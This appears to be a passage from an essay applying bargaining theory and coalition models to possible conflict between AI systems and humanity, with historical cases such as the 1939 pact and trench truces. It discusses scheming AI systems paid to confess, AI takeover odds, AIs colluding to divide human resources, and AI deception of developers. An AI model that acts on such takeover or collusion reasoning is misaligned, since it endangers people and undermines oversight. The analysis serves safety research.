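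An agreement can hold if the two sides have the same beliefs, value the future equally and can divide what they are bargaining over into small enough pieces. Patience matters because the expected winner has to wait for its gains. Ten payments of 10 are worth 100 to an agent that doesn't discount the future, but only about 20 to one that values each payment half as much as the one before. Some of the most important concessions, such as an AI system's acceptance of a working off-switch, can't be divided into small enough pieces.

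### Trade that outgrows the gains from attack

Salib and Goldstein also rely on small steps, because a court can enforce many ordinary sales but not one enormous promise of peace. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims (lawsuits over harm done to them), as corporations already can. An AI system could then invent a vaccine in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Property rights would stop others from taking its earnings, and tort rights would stop people from threatening it with destruction to get a better deal.

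They first consider a simpler right that would protect AI systems from deletion or reprogramming but still let people exploit their work. In their model, an obedient AI system then gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The system obeys because attacking would bring it only 1,000, and humans exploit it because leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000. The peace depends on the exploitation, because if people became more altruistic and left the system alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking.

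This peace is also fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000. They would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and would be left with less than the 3,000 they get by leaving the system alone. And because humans give something up to provide the protection, AI systems have reason to fear that people will later withdraw it.

Trade benefits both sides, so both have a reason to continue it. In the model, each side gets 3 from every round of trade, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 and ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained 5,001 from trade, which is more than the attack is worth.

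This comparison treats 5,000 as the attacker's total, as though attacking would wipe out what it had already earned. A real AI system that had traded for years could attack and still keep its earnings. The value of future trade is what restrains it, so the agreement holds only if the parties can't foresee an end to that trade. Salib and Goldstein likewise say that their result requires a game with no fixed number of rounds.

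They also say that discounting the future would generally just require more rounds. But if an agent discounts by a constant factor δ per round, even an endless series of payments of 3 is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If a round lasts a day, an agent can meet that condition while valuing the next year about 20 percent less than this one, but if a round lasts a year, it can hardly discount the future at all. However, the model may undervalue peace, because trading partners would presumably also keep the 3,000 that each gets when they leave each other alone. Trade would then have to add only 2,000, and δ would have to be above 0.9985.

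Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If peaceful trade is worth V in total to each side, each must believe there is at least a 1,000/(V − 4,000) probability that the other will not attack. That probability is 99.9 percent if trade is worth 5,001, 50 percent if it is worth 6,000, and 17 percent if it is worth 10,000. So trade makes peace much easier to trust only if it is worth a good deal more than an attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights before AI systems become dangerous, as evidence that people intend to cooperate. This would be convincing because people would be giving up work they could otherwise take without paying.

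The proposal also requires people to have something to sell. Whether comparative advantage keeps human work valuable depends on which resource the AI systems lack. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of advanced chips, it gains by paying people to maintain its servers, since people don't need those chips to live. If it is short of energy, people are using what it needs most, and it would do better to seize the world's power supply and let them starve.

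Trade alone gives an AI system a reason for restraint while its power is moderate, but it doesn't stop the system from using its earnings to become powerful enough to win a war with few losses. Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AI systems rights could then delay a conflict but make it worse. To reduce this risk, they suggest forbidding AI systems from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving themselves without human oversight, and giving them no right to copy themselves freely. They also want people to develop better defenses and new skills.

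### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Other proposals call for making deals with AI systems before they become as powerful as humanity. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) concerns AI systems that secretly work against people but have no more than about a 1 percent chance of taking over. People would offer these systems something in return for admitting this and cooperating. The system would have to want something that people can provide fairly easily, and trust people enough not to demand an enormous amount in return. Developers would also have to teach it about the deal in a way that made it keep its side.

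Such a system has little to gain by refusing. If it has a 1 percent chance of winning a pool worth 100 and loses nothing by failing, it values an attempt at 1. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that people will pay, an offer slightly above 2 is enough. At 10 percent, it needs an offer slightly above 10, and at 1 percent it would want the whole pool. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* noted that systems with diminishing returns to resources would accept especially small payments, but only if they believed the offer.

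A party that makes an offer may struggle to be believed. Redwood's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people largely control what an AI system remembers and perceives, so the system can't easily tell whether an offer is real or part of a test. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* also describes credibility as a key obstacle to such deals, but one that is easier to overcome than earlier work suggested. It recommends deals that people can complete soon, in a way the AI can verify, rather than promises the AI has to trust for years.

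In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo develops a longer arrangement that the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested. AI systems would agree to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people would pay them later, after checking that they had kept the agreement. This protects people against paying for nothing, but the AI systems have to trust people for longer.

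A co-author of *Making deals with early schemers* accepts that systems powerful enough to take over probably won't want such a deal. Systems of intermediate strength could try to seize power but might well fail. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, from the news site Transformer, reports supporters' argument that such a system might cooperate if it had the option. This case is the closest to a non-aggression agreement between rough equals, and the payment would have to be much larger. At even odds, A would not accept less than 40 percent of the pool.

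### Agents that can read each other's programs

Software agents may be able to make promises in a way that people can't, by showing each other how they will decide. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this in 2004 under the name program equilibrium, and a few earlier authors had similar ideas. In his setup, A and B each submit a program instead of choosing an action directly, and each program can read the other's code before it decides whether to attack.

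Suppose A submits a program that refrains if B's program is identical to it and otherwise attacks. If B submits the same program, both refrain and get 50 each. If B submits anything else, A's program attacks, so B gets at most 40. Neither gains by switching, so peace is a Nash equilibrium even though they play only once and the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

A drawback of cooperating by comparing programs is that the programs have to match exactly. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charities that each use AI to decide how to spend their last $10,000. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 and gives no weight to the other town. If both spend locally, each gets 30,000 units of value, and if both spend on global warming, each gets 40,000. Yet each does better by spending locally, whatever the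 other does. Their programs could cooperate if they matched, but they probably don't, since each is likely to contain code for its own charity's causes.

In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if, and only if, it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots may seem to be stuck, each waiting for the other, but they cooperate for the following reason:

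1. If there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each will find it and therefore cooperate.
2. So the programs' own rules are enough to prove the statement "If there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate."
3. A result in logic called Löb's theorem says that whenever a formal system can prove a statement of this form, it can also prove the conclusion, in this case that both cooperate.
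4. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages. If a FairBot meets a program that always attacks, it finds no proof that the other program will cooperate, so it attacks too. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates. MIRI's researchers also designed PrudentBot, which takes advantage of some of these unconditional cooperators.

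A simpler design by Oesterheld needs no proofs. His program cooperates unconditionally 1 percent of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may contain another, but every level has a 1 percent chance of ending the chain by cooperating. The chain therefore ends eventually, and every program in it cooperates too. If B submits a program that always attacks, A's program refrains only 1 percent of the time, so B expects 40.2 instead of 50.

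These results assume that each agent runs the code it shows. A real rival could show one program and run another, or replace its program after the other side had disarmed. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the theory explains which programs a rational designer should choose, but not how an agent should learn or reason for itself. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real AI systems to rely on formal proofs, and treat proof as a stand-in for whatever reasoning those systems would use.

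### A shared successor

Two agents that can't trust each other might build a third that both can trust. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people, could supervise the building of a third and gradually hand over power to it, until it was strong enough to carry out their agreement itself. Neither of the two would then have the power to break the deal.

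The successor needs goals that satisfy both agents. It might maximize the sum of A's and B's utilities, which in the earlier example would give the planets to the agent that prefers planets and the stars to the one that prefers stars. But if both want the same resource, and B gets 1.01 units of value from each unit of it while A gets 1, the sum is highest when B gets everything. A successor that maximized the product of their utilities would instead split the resource equally.

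A and B could also merge their goals by rewriting themselves, as the paperclip and thumbtack maximizers did earlier. Building a shared successor instead would let both inspect it as they build it. But either could still hide a bias in the design, and the damage may be impossible to undo once the successor holds most of the power. Until then, either may gain by seizing control of it.

### Commitments that collide

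The power to make binding commitments can also cause a war. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents that can restrict their own future choices before they bargain. Each eventually commits to a program that sets what it will demand and what it will do if bargaining fails. Once each knows the other's program, they either agree on a division or follow their plans for disagreement, which may include fighting.

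Suppose A commits to taking no less than 50 and B to taking no less than 55. A rival that had made no commitment would have accepted either demand, because it would have got at least 45 by accepting and only 40 by fighting. But the demands add up to 105, more than the 100 available, so A and B fight. In DiGiovanni's own example, one agent insists on 50 percent and the other on 70.

The agents could make their commitments conditional. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other agent would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Two agents with this program would split the pool equally. But agents with different ideas of a fair share can still end up in conflict, even if both are willing to compromise.

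Learning about the other's commitments can be risky too. If B expects A to give way when faced with a large demand, B has reason to commit to one early. A might respond by refusing information until it can make its own commitment, so that B gains nothing by committing first. If B does the same, both may make incompatible commitments without knowing it. DiGiovanni therefore doesn't assume that the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium. The model assumes fully credible commitments and no private information, so these failures can happen even without the problems of trust and hidden strength.

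A commenter on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* proposed replacing all-or-nothing threats with limited penalties. Suppose both agents insist on 51. Each takes 50, then destroys anything the other has above 49, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own final share falls short of 51. This leaves each with 47, so they waste 6 units between them, compared with 20 in an open fight. Without the extra half-unit penalty, an agent could demand 70 at no risk, because if the other side refused, the agent would still keep 49, the same as if it had made a smaller excessive demand. The scheme works only if each agent can destroy a little of what the other holds without starting a full war.

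### Whether people could verify an AI system's promise

Yudkowsky and Soares think that two superintelligences could use methods like FairBot's to make deals with each other, but that people could not use them with a superintelligence. They imagine a laboratory negotiating with an AI it has built while a reckless competitor is two months away from creating a superintelligence that would destroy them both. The laboratory could let its AI become superintelligent first if the AI promised to spend a large share of the universe's resources on a good future for people.

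Even if the AI could bind itself, the laboratory would have no way to tell. The AI might be lying, or it might be sincere but wrong about what it will want once it is much more intelligent. It could offer tools for examining its mind, but people would need to know whether those tools worked. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the laboratory to someone deciding whether to pay $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should be more than 80 percent sure that the car works, and the seller's promises don't help. A seller may be honest with mechanics and still cheat customers who wouldn't notice. Similarly, an AI has a practical reason to become trustworthy only if its partner can detect whether it has.

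One reply is to have the AI keep its side of the deal first. In Nardo's arrangement, people check what the AI has done and compensate it afterward, so they don't have to predict what it will become. This could work for research or for a confession of bad intentions. It doesn't help in the case Yudkowsky and Soares describe, where people want the AI to behave well after it has become too powerful to control.

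An imperfect test might also be enough. Suppose the AI keeps 90 percent of the universe's resources under the deal, gets everything if it deceives the laboratory, and gets nothing if the laboratory catches it. If an honest AI always passes the test, the AI does better on average by being honest as long as the laboratory would catch deception more than 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that people can't catch deception even that often, because a clever enough AI would deceive them almost every time. This seems plausible for an AI much more capable than its examiners, but less so for one near human level. Even with an AI near human level, people would have to predict how it would behave after it had changed a great deal.

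Two superintelligences might not be able to verify each other's promises. The MIRI results come from simple programs that can read each other's true source code. A real superintelligence might hide a copy of itself or part of its code, and its rival might not find it. If one is much more capable than the other, it may understand the weaker one's promises while the weaker one can't check the promises it receives. Mutual verification may therefore require the agents to be roughly equal in their ability to understand each other, as well as in their ability to fight.

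## Agreements among three or more agents, and those left out

Two agents that can trust each other's promises can keep peace between themselves, but they can also join forces against a third. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong and each holds a third of the pool. If A and B drive C out and split the pool evenly, each one's share rises from a third to half. C could offer the same deal to A or B, so each agent has reason to fear a deal between the other two.

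### When the stronger group always wins

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled politics without enforceable rules, such as a power struggle inside a junta, in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each agent has a fixed amount of strength, and any group with more than half the total can always expel the rest without losing anything. Those who remain share the resources. No agent can make a binding promise not to expel an ally later, so before joining a group, an agent has to consider whether its new partners would then turn on it.

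If A, B and C each have strength 1, A and B together have two-thirds of the total and can expel C. Each then has half of the remaining strength, and expulsion requires more than half, so neither can expel the other. Because A and B can form a lasting pair without C, the agreement among all three does not last.

If the strengths are 3, 4 and 5, any two agents can still expel the third, but no pair would last.

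| First step | Strengths left | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| **A and B expel C** | 3 and 4 | B expels A |
| **A and C expel B** | 3 and 5 | C expels A |
| **B and C expel A** | 4 and 5 | C expels B |

In each pair, the weaker partner can foresee this and refuses to take part. No agent is strong enough to act alone, so all three stay. The same is true of any three agents of unequal strength if the strongest is weaker than the other two combined.

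Exact equality protects two agents but not three. If two agents each have a strength of 100, neither can expel the other, but if one has 101, it takes everything. Three agents with 100 each are unsafe, while three with 100, 101 and 102 are safe. Lasting groups have 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on members when strengths are exactly equal, and 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on when they are close but unequal. Four near-equals can't form a lasting group because three of them can expel the fourth and then remain stable.

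The strongest agent can also be expelled. If a fourth agent with a strength of 10 joins the agents with 3, 4 and 5, those three have a combined strength of 12 and can expel it. No two of them would join it against the third, because it could then expel both of them. With strengths of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest agent is expelled, because the other three form the only winning group that would last.

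### When fights are uncertain and costly

These results depend on tiny differences in strength because the slightly stronger side always wins. If a side's chance of winning instead equals its share of the total strength, and each agent in a fight loses 10, three equal agents have much less reason to gang up. A and B together would beat C two-thirds of the time, so each would expect 2/3 × 50 − 10 = 23.3, less than the 33.3 it already has. Attacking would be worthwhile only if they won more than about 87 percent of the time.

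Three agents hold resources worth 100 in total, and any two who attack the third win everything 90 percent of the time but lose 20 in the fighting. Odds that high may be realistic if two agents are much more effective together than apart. An attacking pair then expects 90 − 20 = 70. To deter all three possible pairs, a settlement would have to give each pair at least 70, so the three pairs' totals would have to add up to at least 210. But each agent belongs to two pairs, so those totals always add up to 200, and under any division at least one pair can do better by attacking.

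In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on, and here it is empty. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that what a group can secure depends on how everyone else responds, so threats can keep a group from forming. If C could raise A's and B's losses to 15 each, the pair would expect only 60, and an equal division among all three would be safe again.

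Uncertainty can also remove the protection that unequal strengths gave. In the example with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, A, B and C hold 25, 33.3 and 41.7, in proportion to their strength. If B and C attack A, they have a 95 percent chance of winning, and a fight now costs each agent only 5. If they share the winnings in proportion to their strength, B expects 37.2 and C expects 47.8, so both gain. B previously refused to attack because C would expel it next. But if C has only a five-in-nine chance of beating B, it expects 50.6 from that fight, less than the 55.6 it would already have, so it leaves B alone and B no longer has that reason to spare A.

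If C could beat B 90 percent of the time, B could keep at most 15 after their victory, so it would again refuse to join the attack. This kind of three-way peace depends on how severe the conflict between the two winners would be. Anything that helps two agents make credible commitments to each other also makes it safer for them to attack a third.

### Why alliances can disappoint their members

Another problem is that each ally would like the other to do the fighting. Suppose players compete for a prize of 100, each chooses how much to spend, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If A, B and C all fight separately, each spends 22.2 and expects a net gain of 11.1. If A and B instead form an alliance and agree to split the prize evenly, each pays in full for its own effort but gets only half the benefit, so each spends only 5.6. C still spends 22.2 and wins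 two-thirds of the time. A and B are no better off, while C's expected net gain rises to 44.4.

If A and B can bind themselves to contribute, they spend 12.5 each against C's 25 and win half the time. A and B then expect 12.5 each, and C expects 25. So an outsider benefits a great deal when its enemies can't rely on each other. All of these outcomes are worse for A and B than an equal peace, which would give them 33.3 each without any spending.

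### When wealth is also strength

So far, each agent's strength has been fixed, but an agent that robs its neighbors may become more dangerous. In *Pillage and property*, Jordan (2006) lets any group take the wealth of a less powerful group, with certainty and at no cost. A group's power can depend on what each group holds.

In the version where power is wealth, suppose A has 50 and B and C have 25 each. A could rob B if C stood aside. A would then have 75 and could rob C too, so C has reason to side with B. B and C together have 50, enough to hold A off. But if each of the three starts with a third, A and B can take everything C has, and then neither can rob the other because they hold 50 each. An equal division among four lasts for the same reason as an equal division between two.

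Jordan and Obadia (2015), in *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, study pillage games in which the larger group wins and wealth matters only when groups are equal in size. With three agents, the stable divisions are those in which two have half each and the third has nothing. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, find that when three agents differ in strength as well as wealth, they have at most one stable set of divisions, and sometimes none.

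Jordan's theory assumes that robbers lose nothing by attacking, so in it the weak cannot deter the strong by threatening to inflict losses on them. It is most useful for showing that a balance of power can arise without anyone wanting one, and that such a balance may leave some agents with nothing.

### Dividing what belongs to the weak

An agreement between A and B doesn't cover C. Suppose A and B hold 45 units each, and C holds 10 but can't win a fight or do any damage. A and B can each take 5 from C, which leaves them with 50 each, and both still prefer this to fighting each other. Barry complains that the helpless are owed nothing under such bargains, but this is a moral objection and doesn't make the bargain any less stable. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in this way between 1772 and 1795.

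Robbing C can even help A and B keep the peace. If A's chance of winning the whole pool rises to 0.65, A expects 55 from a fight and will accept no less. B can avoid a war by letting A take all of C's 10, which leaves B with the 45 it started with.

A weak agent is safer when a stronger one needs it. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 50, 49 and 2, and the stronger group always wins. B and C together can stop A, but if C were gone, A would expel B, so B won't help A expel C. If A and B had exactly 50 each, neither would need C, and they could safely expel it. C would also lose its protection if B found a stronger partner.

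Being useful to a strong ally also protects an agent only temporarily. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to the many people in history who rose to power and promptly betrayed the backers they no longer needed. They also acknowledge that some European powers mostly kept their agreements with Native American tribes, and that some of those tribes still exist. When one side is much more powerful, the weaker side depends on the stronger side's choices, which are sometimes decent.

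### Whether AI systems would side with one another

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI, coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI would be extremely capable at cooperating with other advanced AI. If this is true, wars between AI systems might be rare, but people might then be in C's position. Two AI systems that could inspect each other's reasoning could rely on each other's promises, while people could neither check those promises nor offer equally reliable ones. Research that helps AI systems cooperate might also help them collude against people.

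In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, the leading American company's AI either takes over the world by itself or merges with its strongest Chinese rival, according to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026).

The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis is only about the ability to cooperate, and an agent that can cooperate with anyone still has to choose its partners. AI systems might have goals as different from each other's as from ours. A system that wants paperclips has no special sympathy for one that wants thumbtacks, and may see it as a much more dangerous rival than humanity. It might prefer human allies because they would be easier to control. This is a good reason to doubt that a conflict would simply be between AI and humans, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep their share. Agents with different goals often have the most to gain by trading with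 each other, so two AI systems could divide humanity's resources according to what each values most.

A shared legal order might give people better protection. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should care more about sharing a law that keeps the peace with future robots than about sharing values with them. AI systems would need property rights and contracts to deal with each other. If two of them could seize human property at will, a third might worry that its own property would be next, just as the weaker partner in a pair fears being expelled.

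However, AI systems may be able to clearly separate those they intend to rob from everyone else. European colonists respected property law among themselves while taking land from people they excluded from its protection. A rule that protected every AI system and no humans could be quite stable if everyone knew who belonged to which group. The legal argument is more convincing if human and AI property are so mixed, through jointly owned companies, loans and pensions, that nobody could take one without damaging the other.

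Trade gives AI systems a reason to protect the people they trade with. If one system makes its money selling medicines to humans, another system that attacks those humans destroys the seller's market, so the seller may defend them or at least refuse to join the attack. This protection lasts only while human customers and workers are worth more to the system than the resources they use.

AI systems might also become dangerous to each other before they become good at cooperating. During a race, letting a rival inspect one's systems could expose weaknesses, so each side may put off adopting the tools that would let them trust each other. The risk to people would then shift from an alliance of AI systems toward a war between them.

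### One powerful AI system or several

Several AI systems might combine against people, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude in *The Polarity Problem* that having several would be safer than having one. They consider systems that plan strategically, seek power and improve themselves, and suppose that each has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. With a single dominant system, people would have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. In a large population of systems, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people might survive with their help. Even if few of the systems shared human values, people might have some influence as part of a coalition, as small states do.

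This comparison assumes that each system's values are independent of the others'. If developers train all of them by similar methods, the methods may work for nearly all or fail for nearly all, and adding more systems would then bring little extra safety. A friendly tenth also helps only if the other nine-tenths have reason to accommodate it. If the others can trust each other and expel the friendly systems with little loss, they will exclude both those systems and humanity. The friendly systems help most when the others are divided or when fighting would cause heavy losses.

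Critics of having many AI projects argue instead that more systems mean more risk. If each system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe, then ten separate systems carry about a 65 percent chance of catastrophe. The strength of this argument depends largely on whether friendly systems can stop a hostile one or attackers have the advantage.

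Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognize that a long war between AI systems could cause civilian casualties. They accept that if such wars were likely enough, gambling once on a single system might be safer. In a 2016 blog post, xuenay is more doubtful that rivalry between AI systems would protect anyone. Xuenay argues that humans might get caught in the crossfire, and that those who tried to play superintelligent agents off against each other would more likely be manipulated by them. Xuenay also cites Nick Bostrom's observation that even simple trading programs have interacted in ways nobody anticipated, as in the stock market "Flash Crash."

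Several systems can balance each other only if they survive long enough to do so. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a leading system that prepares an attack and a later one that prepares a defense. The leader wins if its attack takes less time than the follower's delay plus the time the follower needs to build its defense. If the follower starts 15 days behind and needs 3 days to defend itself, it is safe by day 18, before the leader can complete an attack that takes 30 days. If the follower starts 60 days behind and an attack takes 6, the leader wins before the follower has even started.

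More rivals make an attack less attractive, because the leader has to defeat all of them. If it has a 90 percent chance against each, and the fights are independent, its chance of beating all five is 59 percent when there are five rivals. A system that is unsure whether it is ahead also has more reason to spend its time on defense. But the model assumes that the systems don't bargain, so each attacker acts alone. If two could agree to attack together, they would have more resources and one fewer rival to defeat, so the extra rivals would deter them less.

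Others defend a world of many AI systems on political grounds. Naam, in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, argues that broad access to powerful AI would create checks and balances, and sees little reason in history to trust a single system built by whoever got there first. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* concedes that many systems could lead to repeated takeover attempts and failures to coordinate, but argues that the dangers of one organization controlling AGI are substantial and have received less attention.

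Naam's checks and balances depend on billions of people having AI systems that serve them, which makes people parties to the balance of power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe systems that pursue their own goals. A balance among those systems protects people only to the extent that some of the systems need or care about people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn against pursuing that balance by encouraging more projects to build such systems. More projects would make it harder for humanity to decide not to build them at all, and harder to find and disable a dangerous one.

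## What states, experimental subjects and AI models have done

Several of these arguments predict what rivals will do when they have the chance to attack. The longest record of such behavior comes from states, which sometimes sign agreements not to attack each other.

### Non-aggression pacts and later conflict

In *Contracting for Peace* (2010), Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme examined 75 non-aggression pacts, limiting their study to states that could realistically have fought each other. They found that a pact made military conflict between its signatories less likely, although the effect weakened over time. They explain that a government has more to lose by attacking after it has publicly promised not to. If it breaks its word, it looks deceitful to other governments, which then hesitate to make agreements with it, and it may anger supporters at home who feel that national honor was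 at stake. Political scientists call these penalties audience costs.

Yonatan Lupu and Paul Poast (2016) think that states sign such pacts once their rivalry is over, to publicize the peace rather than create it. Investors and possible allies who remember the old quarrel may still expect a war, and states use the pact to show them that the danger has passed.

In *Allying for Peace*, Long, Nordstrom and Baek (2007) compared the contents of military alliance treaties between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001, including treaties that promised only non-aggression. They followed each pair until the alliance lapsed or both sides used force against each other. Of 3,695 periods of alliance, 135 ended in fighting, or fewer than 4 in 100.

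They then counted how many of three promises each pair had made: not to use force, not to help each other's enemies, and not to interfere in each other's domestic affairs. Each additional promise was associated with a 37 percent lower chance that a pair still at peace would start fighting in a given year. For pairs that had made all three promises, that chance was 75 percent lower than for pairs that had made none. Every pair in this comparison was allied, so the figures don't show how a pact compares with having no treaty.

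Other researchers have found that pacts make no difference, and some have even found more conflict among states that signed them.

### Which states choose to sign

All of these results are hard to interpret because states choose whether to sign. Suppose a pact has no effect. If 100 pairs of states with a 2 percent chance of war sign one, and 100 pairs with a 10 percent chance do not, we should expect two wars among the signatories and ten among the others. A researcher might conclude that the pact had prevented eight wars. If the pairs more likely to fight signed instead, the same pact would seem to cause wars.

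Long and colleagues tried to correct for the fact that states do not choose their allies at random. In the corrected model, each non-aggression promise was associated with a 52 percent lower hazard. But they corrected only for the decision to form an alliance, and they acknowledge that they could not correct for the decision to include particular promises in it.

Another of their results suggests that this second decision matters. They expected treaties with a permanent arbitration commission to keep the peace for longer, but the hazard of peace ending was about 3.7 times as high under these treaties. Arbitrators are unlikely to cause wars, and Long and colleagues suggest that states may create these commissions because they already expect serious quarrels. If so, the other clauses in a treaty may also reflect what its signatories expected, and a promise of non-aggression could as easily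 be a sign of good relations as a cause of them.

Some enemies become allies because they are afraid of fighting each other. The historian Paul Schroeder called the Triple Alliance of 1882 between Germany, Austria and Italy the clearest example. It kept Austria and Italy at peace with each other for more than thirty years, until Italy changed sides in 1915.

The studies also use different definitions of a pact. Lupu and Poast's data contain 137 agreements, but only 29 are called non-aggression pacts. Many of the rest are friendship treaties, often between newly independent countries that wanted diplomatic relations and had little to fight about. At least fifteen are peace treaties or attempted ceasefires. An average over such a mixture is therefore weak evidence about rivals who might otherwise attempt a takeover.

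Few of the signatories were rough equals. Of the 29 agreements called non-aggression pacts, states signed 22 between 1925 and 1941. The Soviet Union signed twelve of them and Nazi Germany six, usually with much weaker neighbors. Long and colleagues found slightly less fighting between allies that were more unequal. However, they cite work by Bearce, Flanagan and Floros that found alliances reduced fighting between members only when the members were close to equal.

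A treaty that settles a dispute may do more to prevent conflict than a bare promise of peace. Stanford FSI's *Claims, treaties, and resolution of territorial disputes* describes research by Schultz and Jones finding that military conflict is less likely after a treaty settles who owns a territory. The way the treaty divides the territory explains only part of the difference. Fear of penalties for breaking the treaty might explain the rest. But states violate simple non-aggression pacts more often than these treaties, which suggests that the penalties for breaking a promise are not a strong restraint on their own.

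### The pact of 1939

Governments that intended to overturn the existing order used non-aggression pacts to gain time to rearm. Hitler feared that other countries would attack Germany before it had rearmed, and the first phase of his army's expansion was not due to end until 1937. In 1934 he agreed to a ten-year declaration of non-aggression with Poland, which made a joint attack by Poland and France less likely. The Polish leader Józef Piłsudski doubted that the peace would last five years. He said of his pacts with Germany and the Soviet Union that "we are sitting on two stools." Hitler renounced the declaration in April 1939.

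Both sides gained time from this agreement, but the delay favored Germany. Like the rising side in the earlier power-shift example, Germany had reason to wait regardless of what it planned to do later, so Poland could infer very little about those plans from Germany's signature.

On August 23, 1939, Germany signed another ten-year pact, this time with the Soviet Union. The two governments promised to settle any dispute through friendly discussion or, if necessary, arbitration. A secret protocol divided Eastern Europe between them, and within four weeks both had invaded Poland. Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, 22 months after signing.

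For those 22 months, the pact worked much like the earlier example in which A and B share what belongs to C. Each side took territory from a weaker country and avoided a war it did not yet want. Several restraints on Germany then disappeared. After defeating France in 1940, Germany no longer had to fear a large land war in the west. The division of Poland had also given Germany and the Soviet Union a common border, and among the allied pairs that Long and colleagues studied, a common border was associated with a hazard almost seven times as high. A surprise attack also offered a large advantage, and the Germans destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground in the first days of the invasion.

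Audience costs could do little to restrain Hitler, because he expected to win so completely that he would not need partners later. The pact's failure shows that a written promise adds little when one side intends to leave nobody able to punish a breach. One failure can't show that pacts in general are useless, and Stalin may have got the delay he wanted.

### Truces in the trenches

On quiet parts of the Western Front in the First World War, British and German units sometimes avoided doing each other serious harm for weeks at a time, without a treaty and against orders. Artillery crews fired at the same hour each day so the other side could take cover. Snipers hit harmless targets to show what they could do if the truce broke down. Robert Axelrod described this system in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), drawing on the historian Tony Ashworth's study of trench warfare.

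Axelrod attributes the truces to repetition. The same units faced each other for long periods, and neither could gain much from a small attack or destroy the other with a large one. Each could therefore credibly threaten to retaliate the next day. The soldiers did not need to like each other, although they sometimes became friendly after a truce began.

Commanders eventually ended many of the truces by ordering frequent raids on enemy trenches. They expected prisoners or bodies as proof, so faking a raid was much harder than firing a harmless bombardment. The raids brought retaliation, and the restraint broke down.

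The evidence comes mostly from letters, diaries and unit records, which are more useful for understanding how truces worked than for estimating how common they were. The truces were also between soldiers who had little to gain personally from winning the war, while their governments, which stood to gain a great deal, kept fighting. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, point out that both sides soon learned from trench warfare that neither would win quickly, yet they did not make peace. They suggest that each government still hoped for lasting dominance over its rivals after the war.

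### When a longer future led to more fighting

McBride and Skaperdas tested this idea with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each pair competed for 100 points a round. In the first round, each player paid 30 points for what amounted to weapons, then chose to split the prize or fight for it, with a coin flip deciding the winner. If both chose to split, each kept 20 points after paying for weapons, and they repeated the split and the payment in every later round. If either chose to fight, the fight destroyed 30 points. The winner then received the full 100 in each later round without paying for weapons, while the loser received nothing.

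The experimenters varied the chance that another round would follow.

| Chance of another round | Average points from splitting | Average points from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| **0.5** | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| **0.75** | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A fight wastes 30 points once, while peace wastes 60 in every round, because both players keep paying for weapons. In the first round they pay in either case, so only the later rounds matter. If the chance of another round is q, the expected number of later rounds is q/(1 − q), and fighting is better on average when

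60 × q/(1 − q) > 30,

which means that q must be above one-third. The players are equally strong and neither is growing stronger. They fight to stop paying for an armed peace, the same motive that Garfinkel and Syropoulos found in their model of trade.

The results support the prediction that a longer future can cause fighting, though many students did not behave as predicted. Of the 72 students, 39 chose to fight more often than in the one-round game both when the chance of another round was 0.5 and when it was 0.75. Three always fought and five never did. Raising the chance from 0.5 to 0.75 made little difference overall. A student who dislikes risk might reasonably split rather than fight at either chance.

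In the one-round game, players chose to fight more than a quarter of the time, even though fighting reduced the average payoff from 20 to 5. Because either player could start a fight alone, about half of the pairs fought. If each player independently chooses to split rather than fight 73 percent of the time, both will split 53 percent of the time, close to the 51 percent the experimenters observed. Conflict can therefore be common even in a fairly peaceful population when peace requires both sides to agree.

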